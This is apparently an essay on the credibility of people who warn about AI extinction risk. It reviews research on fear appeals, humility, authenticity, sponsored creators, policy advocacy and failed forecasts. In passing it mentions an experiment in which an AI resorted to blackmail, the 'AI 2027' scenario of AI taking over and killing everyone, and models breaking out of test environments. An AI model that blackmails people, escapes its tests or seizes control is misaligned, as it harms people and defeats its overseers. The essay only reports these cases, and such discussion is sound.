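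Even in health, researchers have rarely checked what people do after seeing a frightening message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that such messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its frightening message did not lead more people to get a tetanus vaccination.

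### Anger and humility

None of these reviews measured trust in the speaker, but a 2019 experiment by Lars König and Regina Jucks did. Participants watched an online scientific debate in which one debater, introduced as either a scientist or a lobbyist, spoke either neutrally or aggressively. They trusted him less and found his information less credible when he was aggressive. They also trusted him less when he was introduced as a lobbyist, but this didn't affect how credible they found his information. If people hearing about AI risk react the same way, an OpenAI employee's tone may hurt the credibility of his argument more than his employer's name does.

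A claim can be frightening without being aggressive. "This could kill us all" is not a personal attack, but calling Sam Altman a murderer is. Opponents may ignore this distinction. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was among the industry figures who blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That doesn't show the book caused the attack, and Lehane had an interest in making his company's critics look dangerous. But his accusation applied to the whole movement, including people who had never used aggressive language.

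Humility seems to have the opposite effect from aggression. Psychologists define "intellectual humility" as a willingness to recognise the limits of one's knowledge and accept that one may be wrong. Jonah Koetke and colleagues ran five studies on intellectual humility with 2,034 people. When the researchers described a scientist as intellectually humble, participants trusted the scientist more and were more likely to believe the research. In one study they were also more willing to follow the scientist's recommendations.

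In those experiments, the researchers described the scientist as humble, but a real speaker has to show humility without that help. Koetke and colleagues tested things a scientist might say to seem humble in their fifth study, but did not claim the same gain in trust for them. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that modest wording helps. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to accept an online health article when it used phrases like "is presumably similar" instead of "is similar".

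A speaker can be both humble and alarming. Geoffrey Hinton openly revises his forecasts and takes into account the views of colleagues who disagree, but he still tells people that AI might wipe them out.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The research described so far concerns dangers other than AI. The most direct comparison of messages about AI is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

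Messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three about children also did well, with similar scores. Existential risk came last. It was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics".

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety, and their two co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want rules to prevent it, which makes a poor result for extinction messages more believable coming from them. But they also wanted to make the case for campaigns that start with jobs and children and then turn public pressure into broader rules, such as safety tests before a model's release. They tested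 only three extinction messages, and better-written ones might have been more persuasive.

The method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show how much any of them would achieve alone, and even the lowest-ranked message might persuade people. Participants also didn't have to sign or send anything. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain, which is a difficulty for a plan to mobilise the public over jobs.

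Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly with terror management theory, which holds that people become defensive when reminded of death. They admit that they have no direct evidence for this in the case of AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several of the theory's predictions about when mentioning death should make a frightening message stronger or weaker, and found support for none. Those predictions were narrower than the claim that people ignore talk of extinction, so the theory could still explain this result. A simpler explanation is that people know what losing a job is like.

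The survey took place on 20 and 21 October 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the polls of September 2026. Extinction may sound less abstract now, but fears about jobs may have grown too, so the ranking could be the same.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out other worries

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think people who worry about extinction will stop worrying about biased or deceptive AI. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises the study, which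 came out in April 2025.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of it but no less concerned about present harms. People in every condition worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from current ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out, but it doesn't rule out competition for attention within institutions. Newspapers have limited space and Senate committees can hold only so many hearings, so extinction risk could displace bias from both even if every voter cared about both issues. Participants also read only a few headlines, while real audiences have heard such warnings for years.

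Extinction messages did worse than messages about jobs in the Seismic comparison, but in the experiments extinction headlines still frightened the people who read them. The ranking may matter to a campaigner who has thirty seconds of a voter's time, but a scientist answering a journalist's question about extinction only needs to know whether an honest answer will have any effect.

### The dispute over plain alarm

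Some people who fear that AI will kill everyone warn legislators about other dangers instead, such as AI helping terrorists to make biological weapons, because these sound more respectable. Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2025 that this is a serious mistake. He thinks speakers often mention extinction apologetically, as if it were a shameful eccentricity, and then blame the idea rather than their own embarrassment when listeners don't respond.

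Soares advises people to state the danger they actually fear, as plainly as they would if everyone already considered it a sensible worry. He argues that a speaker who spends a meeting on biological weapons loses the chance to discuss superintelligence, and may seem unreliable when they return a year later to say that everyone is about to die. He adds that listeners may sense the speaker is holding something back. His evidence comes mostly from his own meetings, including a dinner in Washington in late 2024 where his bluntness was received better than the other guests had expected.

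Another AI safety researcher objected to the advice about tone. A blogger had once criticised him for treating strange beliefs as obvious during a talk. He replied that if a speaker acts as if a disputed claim were obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, doesn't know how many people disagree, or is an ideologue. They also find it harder to say that the claim isn't obvious to them and ask for the reasons. He prefers to signal which claims he expects people to find easy and which hard. He also doubted that the dinner proved much about courage, since the guests may simply have been ready to hear that claim.

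Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to talk down to an audience. He complained that insiders argue over whether the chance of doom is 25% or 90% and forget to mention that both camps think companies are recklessly building something they don't understand. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because Soares is mainly concerned with the content of the warnings and his critic with their delivery.

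The research on fear gives Soares some support, because frightening messages rarely backfire, and the research on humility supports his critic. A speaker can apply both findings. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the research group Palisade, tells strangers in bars and airports that he is an AI researcher and thinks "we might all die", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They usually ask him to explain. His account is an anecdote, and they may just be polite, but he states the danger without assuming that anyone already agrees.

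Someone can honestly express unqualified alarm only if they hold an unqualified view. One participant in the dispute put the risk at about 25% and could imagine many ways an attempt to stop AI would make things worse. He said he therefore couldn't honestly tell people that the whole thing was ridiculous and should stop, at least without saying what kind of stop he had in mind. If he followed Soares's example too closely, he would be feigning certainty.

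A more extreme proposal is to shock people first and add the caveats once they are paying attention. Its supporters complain that the AI safety community wasted the publicity around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by quibbling over whether "everyone dies" was quite accurate. But deliberately leaving out doubts is a reporting bias, and listeners who later discover it have good reason to suspect the next warning too.

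### What makes a speaker seem authentic

Soares claims that listeners notice when someone is holding back. This concerns perceived authenticity, a listener's impression that a speaker's words match their real thoughts and character. Authenticity differs from honesty, because a press officer can read out an accurate statement without revealing what she thinks. Perceived authenticity also differs from evidence of sincerity, such as giving up a fortune, since an actor can seem authentic without meaning what he says.

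Researchers measure perceived authenticity by asking people how much they agree with statements about a speaker. The German researchers Simon Luebke and Ines Engelmann developed a three-part scale for politicians. It measures whether people see a politician as down-to-earth ("ordinariness"), as acting in line with his or her stated beliefs ("consistency"), and as speaking spontaneously rather than from a script ("immediacy").

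A speaker can do well on one part of authenticity and badly on another. Coxon's "blood money" remark at Stanford sounded unscripted, but his conduct didn't match his words because he still held the OpenAI shares he was talking about.

In 2020, Lise Saffran and colleagues developed a measure of how authentic scientists seem. They wanted to know whether people see an individual behind the institution and the research. In experiments, they tested whether telling a story could strengthen that impression, and they report that some kinds of narrative can. Their results broadly matched older research on trust and credibility, so authenticity may partly be a new name for qualities that psychologists already measured. Saffran and colleagues think it adds something useful, because a person can seem competent without coming across as an individual.

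That distinction matters for AI researchers, whom Americans already rate as competent. A researcher could explain when she first became worried and what she did about it, which a company statement would leave out. But if a group of rationalists she joined at university convinced her, saying so may confirm a listener's suspicion that she adopted her friends' beliefs.

Polish can make a speaker seem scripted and therefore less authentic. Media training teaches people to prepare a few key messages and return to them whatever the interviewer asks. If a speaker clumsily repeats a sentence about "responsible innovation" three times in four minutes, viewers reasonably infer that a communications department wrote it. Company insiders run the greatest risk, because listeners already suspect them of saying what their employer wants.

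People are poor at spotting skilful evasion. In 2011 the psychologists Todd Rogers and Michael Norton played people versions of a mock political debate in which a candidate gave the same answer about health care to different questions. Most listeners didn't notice the dodge when the question was about illegal drugs, but they noticed much more often when it was about terrorism. Listeners also preferred a speaker who smoothly answered the wrong question to one who stumbled over the right one. So media training may make a speaker seem less authentic mainly when it's bad enough to show, and an untrained researcher who mumbles won't necessarily seem sincere.

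Public attention can make people suspicious. *They never appear on TV*, a study of how people in South Africa and Germany view scientists who appear in the media, asked respondents what makes such a scientist trustworthy. Most named qualities such as expertise and integrity. A few distrusted the scientists because they were so visible, and others thought they were too close to politicians. These were individual comments, so they don't show how common such distrust is. They do suggest a drawback to Coxon's hundred million views, since some people will assume that anyone seen so widely wanted the attention.

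### Speaking as a professional or as an influencer

In 2026 a physicist who had left technical AI safety research to work for ControlAI published advice for people like himself. He argued that audiences see a public speaker as either a professional, whom they listen to only for their expertise, or an influencer, whom they follow partly for their personal and political opinions. He therefore advised people who warn about AI to limit their public statements to those warnings, answers to related questions and proposed solutions.

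He thinks ignoring this does serious harm because concern about AI still crosses party lines. If a researcher also posts about immigration, half the audience may decide that she is on the other political side, and that AI risk is that side's issue. Opponents can also save the post and use it later against her or her colleagues. He cites Bernie Sanders as an example of the right instinct. In a public conversation, Hinton made several political digs that Sanders probably agreed with, and each time Sanders steered him back to AI.

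The experiments on party labels and declared values support this advice, since fictional scientists did better on average when they had no party label and declared no values. Declining to answer a question outside one's field also shows intellectual humility, so it needn't sound evasive.

Some readers were unconvinced. One objected that supposedly neutral experts who speak only about their own field have lost much of their influence, and that their record on subjects like climate change and the pandemic is mixed. He also argued that people are very good at guessing an expert's politics, so silence looks like concealment. He would rather have a doctor say that large gatherings spread disease, and then add, as a personal opinion, that a particular protest is worth the risk. Another reader thought that experts lack conviction, so people end up listening to an influencer who sounds sure that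 the scientists are lying.

The second complaint doesn't really conflict with the advice, because someone can speak with conviction about AI and say nothing about immigration. The first is harder to answer. Participants in the experiments met strangers for a few minutes, whereas a listener who has followed a scientist for two years will have learned a great deal that the scientist never announced. With that listener, frankness may hurt the scientist's credibility less than the experiments suggest, and reticence may hurt it more.

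ControlAI's defenders point out that more than a hundred British politicians have signed its statement on extinction risk, which is impressive for a small group. But politicians are used to briefings from specialists and expect them to keep to their subject. Keeping to the subject may work less well with people who get their news from someone whose home life they have watched for years.

### Paid online creators

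The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that AI safety groups had tried to reach those people through online creators who already had an audience. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of the content they made in that time was about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month.

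ControlAI has drawn far more views by paying creators than through its own YouTube channel, whose videos received just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator received 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million. These numbers measure attention, not belief. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said that his video about an Anthropic experiment failed until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views, though nobody knows how many of those viewers trusted him more afterwards.

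Creators also have the qualities Luebke and Engelmann list. They seem ordinary and unscripted, and their followers have had years to judge whether they are consistent. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, was born in Kenya and has lived mostly in London. Her audience is about 70% women and includes many people from the African diaspora, and she mostly discusses AI in terms of work. A viewer who would never watch Soares may listen to her, and she can talk about jobs without hiding a different concern, because jobs were already her subject.

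Payment puts that authenticity at risk. It also weakens a warning as evidence, because a sponsor's money makes the warning more likely whether or not the danger is serious. Hank Green, who presents SciShow and did the paid post with ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes all the views seriously but leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He said he wanted to show his viewers a variety of opinions, and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without a sponsor. His candour is admirable, but given what he said, the sponsored episode can't count as his own testimony that extinction is likely, though viewers can still judge its arguments.

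Research on advertising suggests that disclosing such payments makes a creator's message less credible. Martin Eisend and colleagues combined the results of 61 papers on sponsored content in 2020 and found this effect. They also found that disclosure lowered people's opinion of the brand and the source, and made people more likely to recognise the content as advertising and to resist it. Most of this research concerns companies selling products. Viewers may be more forgiving of a charity that gains no sales, or less forgiving if they expect a science presenter to choose his subjects for scientific reasons.

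Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't guarantee that people will discount a message by the right amount. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised made some allowance for the bias, but not enough.

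Secret payments carry a different risk, because a creator who hid that an AI safety group had paid her would make David Sacks's talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" easier to believe, even if she meant everything she said. Some creators who supported the Democrats faced a similar problem in August 2025, when Wired reported that a programme called Chorus was paying them up to $8,000 a month under contracts that limited what they could say about the money. Much of the criticism that followed fell on the creators, including some who said nobody had told them what to post.

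## Policy advocacy and predictions that fail

A researcher who isn't paid to warn about AI can still lose listeners' trust by asking for a policy they dislike or by predicting something that doesn't happen. Many scientists avoid talking about policy partly because they fear losing credibility. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 58% of scientists were willing to engage in advocacy, but only 29% did.

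### What a call for action costs a scientist

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether the fear is justified. More than 1,200 American adults read the biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post by him, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*. The post came in six versions. One reported a recent finding, one described the risks of climate change, one set out the pros and cons of several policies, and one called for action in general terms. The other two each called for a specific policy, either limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants or more nuclear power plants.

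Only the call for nuclear power reduced Wilson's credibility, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* reports that the loss was slight. Participants' opinion of scientists in general hardly changed. The coal limit was just as specific as the nuclear proposal but did not reduce Wilson's credibility, although *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the publisher's press release, concludes that people object more to specific proposals than to general ones. Kotcher's team thought that what a scientist advocates matters more than the fact that they advocate.

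The experiment tested a mild kind of advocacy. Participants saw one post by a meteorologist, whose profession the researchers chose because people tend to trust weather forecasters. Participants didn't see him march, get arrested or repeat his demand for years.

The same research group tested more policies in the autumn of 2015. For *Controversy matters* (2017), 2,453 American adults read a newspaper opinion article in which Wilson described the dangers of flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some versions also included a mild proposal or a controversial one. Participants then rated his credibility from 1 to 8. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) fixed errors in the data, which did not change the conclusions. The table uses the corrected figures to show how each proposal changed Wilson's credibility compared with describing the danger alone.

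| Danger | Mild proposal | Change | Controversial proposal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | Signs about hand-washing | +0.22 (unclear) | Compulsory yearly flu shots | −0.38 |
| Severe weather | Weather alerts | +0.28 | Limits on coastal building | +0.26 |
| Climate change | Tax rebates for solar panels | +0.30 | Binding regulation | −0.01 (unclear) |
| Marijuana | Warning labels | −0.05 (unclear) | Binding regulation | −0.17 (unclear) |

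"Unclear" marks a difference that chance could easily explain. Compulsory flu shots were the only proposal that clearly hurt Wilson, and limits on coastal building helped him even though participants thought them controversial. Beall and colleagues suggest that a vaccine mandate feels personal because it applies to everybody, while few people own land by the sea. Participants who read about compulsory flu shots were also less likely to think Wilson wanted to serve the public, and more likely to think he was promoting himself or his politics.

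### The politics people read into a warning

A scientist who proposes no policy can still seem political. Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, analysed the answers of 808 people who had read only Wilson's description of a danger. These respondents apparently came from the same 2015 survey, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

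Wilson's article didn't mention a party or an ideology. Yet participants rated him almost half a point more conservative on a five-point scale when he warned about marijuana than when he warned about flu or severe weather, and about a quarter of a point more liberal when he warned about climate change. Both ratings were still close to the middle of the scale.

He also seemed less credible on controversial subjects. Compared with flu, his score was 0.56 points lower for marijuana and 0.33 points lower for climate change. His perceived politics didn't explain this loss across the whole sample, but they mattered when Vraga and colleagues looked at liberals and conservatives separately. When he warned about marijuana, seeming conservative raised his credibility with conservatives and lowered it with liberals. When he warned about climate change, seeming liberal generally lowered his credibility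 with conservatives without raising it with liberals.

In 2025, Americans' views of AI scientists had little to do with their ideology, so a warning about AI probably revealed little about the speaker's politics. That may be changing, since YouGov's polls show liberals becoming more worried about AI than conservatives. If concern about AI becomes a liberal attitude, researchers who call AI dangerous will start to look liberal even if they say nothing about policy.

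### Evidence from other countries

In *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024) asked 8,441 people in ten countries, including China, Turkey, Germany and the United States, to rate invented scientists and their findings. Participants found scientists who engaged in public activism more trustworthy, which the researchers had not expected. The results differed little between democracies and autocracies.

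In January 2025 van Sebille and colleagues gave 996 Dutch adults an article in which a professor discussed replacing garden tiles with plants, which cools cities. Some read a neutral version, and others read one in which he told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers of the second version found him slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive and caring, but they didn't feel more called to act. The second version also divided readers a little, since those less concerned about climate change tended to find him less credible when he campaigned.

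The second version combined advocacy with a personal story and proof that the professor followed his own advice, so the experiment can't show which of these helped him. It was also about garden tiles, which few people feel strongly about.

People also tend to approve of advocacy by scientists when asked directly. In a 2021 study that van Sebille and colleagues cite, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said that climate scientists should actively advocate specific policies. Participants saw a fictional scientist who did so as less objective, but no less honest or trustworthy. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), a survey of 71,922 people, found that majorities in most countries wanted scientists to engage more in policymaking.

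A review described in Scimex's *Distrust in climate scientists comes from a minority* reaches a conclusion similar to Kotcher's. Climate scientists can safely call for more action in general, but the effect of asking for a particular policy depends on how popular that policy is.

### Asking for a pause or a ban

If the same holds for AI, a researcher can ask for a pause without losing much credibility as long as listeners like the idea. Many Americans might like it, since most think AI is developing too fast and would accept slower development in exchange for independent safety standards. A pause is also more like the limits on coastal building than the flu mandate, because it would restrict a few companies and barely affect most people. A ban that took ChatGPT away from people who rely on it at work would be closer to the mandate.

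A popular demand can become unpopular once the speaker explains how to enforce it. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He meant this as a last resort in enforcing an international agreement, but many critics mainly remembered the airstrike. Speakers who ask only for "a pause" face the same problem later, when an interviewer asks what should happen if China refuses.

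Climate research is a poor guide to AI in several respects. When Dario Amodei asks for rules, listeners may suspect that he wants to shut out Anthropic's competitors. Wilson had nothing to sell, and no version of his post or article gave people a similar reason for suspicion. His article also claimed that research by many other experts supported his proposal, and nobody can honestly say that about a ban on superintelligence.

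Climate scientists also face an audience that has largely taken sides. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Global study finds trust in climate scientists split across political spectrum* reports that right-leaning people trusted climate scientists less than left-leaning people did in a study of 26 countries. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (2025) cites research showing that Americans trust climate scientists less than scientists in general, and that the gap is larger among conservatives. One more post from Wilson may change little when people already have firm opinions about scientists like him. More people are undecided about AI researchers, so calling for a ban could help or hurt a speaker's credibility more.

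Finally, a proposal has to match the severity of the danger. Mild proposals never clearly hurt Wilson and sometimes helped him, but someone who says AI may kill everyone and then asks only for warning labels will seem not to believe his own warning. Listeners may doubt him for the same reason they doubt a climate researcher who flies a lot. Nobody appears to have tested whether asking for too little hurts the credibility of a speaker who warns of extinction.

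### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much slower to build than to destroy. He asked 103 students to imagine 45 news events about a nuclear power plant near their homes and to rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The events that lowered trust had much larger effects than those that raised it. The only trust-raising event with a strong effect was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal power to shut the plant down. By that standard, Amodei's promise to let outside evaluators publish what they find at Anthropic may earn little trust, because the evaluators can't stop anything the company does.

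Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. An accident is a visible event that happens at a specific time, whereas good management is mostly days when nothing happens. People give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Distrust also tends to last, because people avoid anyone they distrust and interpret that person's actions in the worst way.

Slovic's students were judging managers who promise safety, and an accident shows that such a promise was false. When someone warns of disaster, each year without one seems to show that the warning was false. But uneventful years are less memorable than accidents, and if people find bad news more believable, those who warn start with an advantage. The asymmetry may therefore be weaker for them than for companies that offer reassurance.

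The listener's existing opinion matters too. A 2004 survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, by Poortinga and Pidgeon, also found that bad news affected trust more than good news. But people with firm opinions gave more weight to whichever news agreed with them, and only those in the middle clearly gave more weight to bad news. So a failed prediction about AI would probably matter most to people who haven't made up their minds.

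### False alarms on icy roads

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf appears. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested for the same effect in the laboratory. In the experiment, 354 students played a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 60 nights, they saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads, which cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, the company paid a $5,000 penalty. Salting therefore made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

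Most students also received advice from a computer program. It recommended salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the student. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights. In the last column, 1.00 means that students with advice acted no differently from students without it.

| Chance of freezing that triggered a warning | Warnings | False alarms | Freezing nights with no warning | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Compliance |
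|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students whose program warned at a 10% chance of freezing saw nine more false alarms than those whose program warned at 20%. They trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Raising the threshold to 30% reduced false alarms further but made no clear difference. At a 40% threshold, the program missed most of the freezing nights, and students ignored its advice even though they trusted the forecasts no less than the other groups did.

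Giving the probability helped more than reducing false alarms. When the program warned at 20% and students could also see the chance of freezing, compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20. A student who sees a 25% chance of freezing knows that the night will probably stay mild, so a mild night doesn't look like a mistake. Other experiments with similar games suggest that false alarms do more harm when the advice is a flat recommendation to act, because it sounds certain.

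Even the program with the most sensible threshold gave a false alarm 64% of the time. A good warning system can be wrong more often than right if an unnecessary precaution does much less harm than a missed danger. Many people who want to pause AI reason this way, because they think extinction would be far worse than a delay. If they are right about that, they should warn even when catastrophe is unlikely, and most such warnings will look unnecessary afterwards.

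Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. But studies of hurricanes have found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily would leave again. Warnings about AI also differ from the warnings about icy roads, because the students learned after each of sixty nights whether the warning had been right, and nobody can learn how reliable extinction warnings are through that kind of repetition.

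### GPT-2 and the pause letter

Critics often accuse OpenAI of raising a false alarm over GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The model could write passable paragraphs on many subjects, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to fabricate news, impersonate others and produce spam. It therefore released only a small version at first, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

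When OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, critics accused it of seeking publicity. People still mock the company over the phrase "too dangerous to release", which came from headlines. OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Holding the model back couldn't have prevented misuse for long, since two computer scientists from Brown University built their own version by August with about $50,000 of computing.

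OpenAI's fears proved exaggerated for GPT-2 but reasonable for its successors, which people have used for all three purposes. Some listeners may hold the episode against Anthropic as well, because its co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time.

Critics in 2026 recalled the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause as another false alarm. Serazio begins his commentary with a model that has "gone rogue" and experts who demand a moratorium, then reveals that this happened three and a half years earlier. He calls the alarm of September 2026 "the latest AI-extinction panic". He grants that the risks may be real, but the comparison encourages readers to think that the experts were wrong last time.

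The letter asked for a six-month pause and did not predict a catastrophe by any date. Companies ignored it and built much more powerful systems. Humanity survived, so anyone who had expected the next model to be disastrous was wrong. But the letter also complained of an out-of-control race, and by September 2026 Amodei was asking for the race to slow down. Elon Musk may have hurt the letter's credibility more than any failed prediction did, by signing it and then announcing his own AI company less than four months later.

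### Forecasts with a date

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and been wrong about the timing, but not the direction. People often quote his estimate of extinction risk, and this prediction is part of his record even though it wasn't a warning of catastrophe.

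Vague terms can make even a forecast with a deadline hard to judge. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Critics said that autumn that he was wrong, because most programmers still wrote much of their own code. He replied that the forecast had already come true at Anthropic and some of the companies it worked with. He hadn't said whose code he meant, so listeners could judge the forecast by what they already thought of him.

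A memorable date can also hide what a forecaster believes. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and, in one of two endings, later kills everyone. They explained that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. They thought these events would more likely than not come after 2027, but many people will remember only the title.

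Jacob Coxon's resignation post carries a similar risk. He wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". This was a claim about what they believe is possible, so it won't become false if everyone is alive in 2031, but opponents will probably quote it then as a failed prediction.

### The worry of 2023

In 2023, after a wave of open letters and interviews, a member of the AI safety community worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away. By 2028, he feared, people would have seen AI's benefits and some lesser harms, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade again, just as the real danger approached.

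His comparison was with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that used computer models to argue that unchecked economic growth would end in collapse. Many people remember it as wrongly predicting that the world would run out of resources by 2000, although its main scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century. He advised people who warn about AI to say openly that the danger might be decades away, and to explain why governments should act now anyway. He also advised them to work with researchers concerned about present harms, who would probably look right sooner.

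One reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things even if the most dangerous systems were decades away, so people in 2033 would see that the technology mattered and wouldn't accuse anyone of crying wolf. The author conceded that this was plausible, perhaps likely. Another reader predicted instead that people who enjoyed AI's benefits and saw no disaster would conclude that "doomers" had delayed something wonderful. A third expected AI to keep causing visible harm, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide.

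The incidents of 2026 support the first and third readers. After the attack on Hugging Face, it was clear that AI was more capable and harder to control than in 2023. Most Americans did not treat the earlier warnings as a joke, and by September most were worried about human survival. People who worried in 2023 now seem to have been too pessimistic about the first few years.

People who read about an attack that Hugging Face contained on its own may still decide that the danger is manageable. Business school professors Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have studied how people react to near misses, such as hurricanes that spare their homes. People become less cautious when they see a near miss as a disaster they avoided, and more cautious when they see it as one that almost happened. A speaker can encourage the second view of the break-in by explaining what would have happened if nobody had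 noticed it. But a speaker who presents every incident as the start of a catastrophe is raising more alarms that may prove false.

### Unlucky warnings and wrong ones

A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry. The same is true of someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, but a safe outcome is still some evidence against them.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 20%, another puts it at 1%, and a listener thinks each figure is equally likely to be right. The first expert's forecast implies a 0.8 probability of no catastrophe, and the second's implies 0.99. If there is no catastrophe, the listener's confidence in the first figure should fall from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.99), or about 45%. If the first expert had said 90%, the listener's confidence would fall to about 9%.

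Repeated failed warnings do more damage. If the first expert gave 20% warnings about five unrelated dangers, the second gave each 1%, and none of the dangers materialised, the listener's confidence in the first would fall to about 26%. This is a good reason to record how predictions turn out, and for speakers not to attach a frightening number to every new model.

Some warnings are conditional. Aaron Scher of MIRI says that building superintelligence with today's methods would go catastrophically wrong. If nobody builds it, his claim remains untested no matter how much time passes. A warning can also prevent what it predicts, as partly happened when warnings about the year 2000 led programmers to repair old software. People who warn can misuse both points to excuse any failed prediction, so they should say beforehand what would show that they were wrong.

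If listeners judge only by whether extinction has happened, a speaker's record can get worse but never better. Correct predictions about earlier stages can improve it. Someone who said in 2023 that models would start breaking out of their test environments within five years deserves more trust after July 2026, and someone who called that impossible deserves less. Someone who said only that AI was dangerous doesn't earn the same credit, because almost any bad news would have seemed to confirm it.

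## How much the messenger matters, and which way the influence runs

A trusted speaker persuades people more than a distrusted one, but experiments suggest that the difference is modest and shrinks within weeks. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, combined experiments that varied who delivered a message. Among studies with statistically significant results, the source explained an average of 9% of the variation in persuasion, and whether the source was an expert explained 16%. Both averages are probably too high, because they leave out studies that found no significant effect.

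*The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) covers 53 sets of data from 4,502 people and is not restricted to significant results. Some participants thought a message came from a credible source, and others thought it came from a source with little credibility. The credible source had an advantage of 0.35 or 0.42, depending on the statistical method, on the same d scale as the effects of frightening messages.

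With an effect size of 0.35, there is about a 60% chance that a random person who heard the credible source agrees with the message more than a random person who heard the less credible one. The choice of source explains only about 3% of the variation in agreement. The effect is about as large as that of a frightening message compared with a milder one or none.

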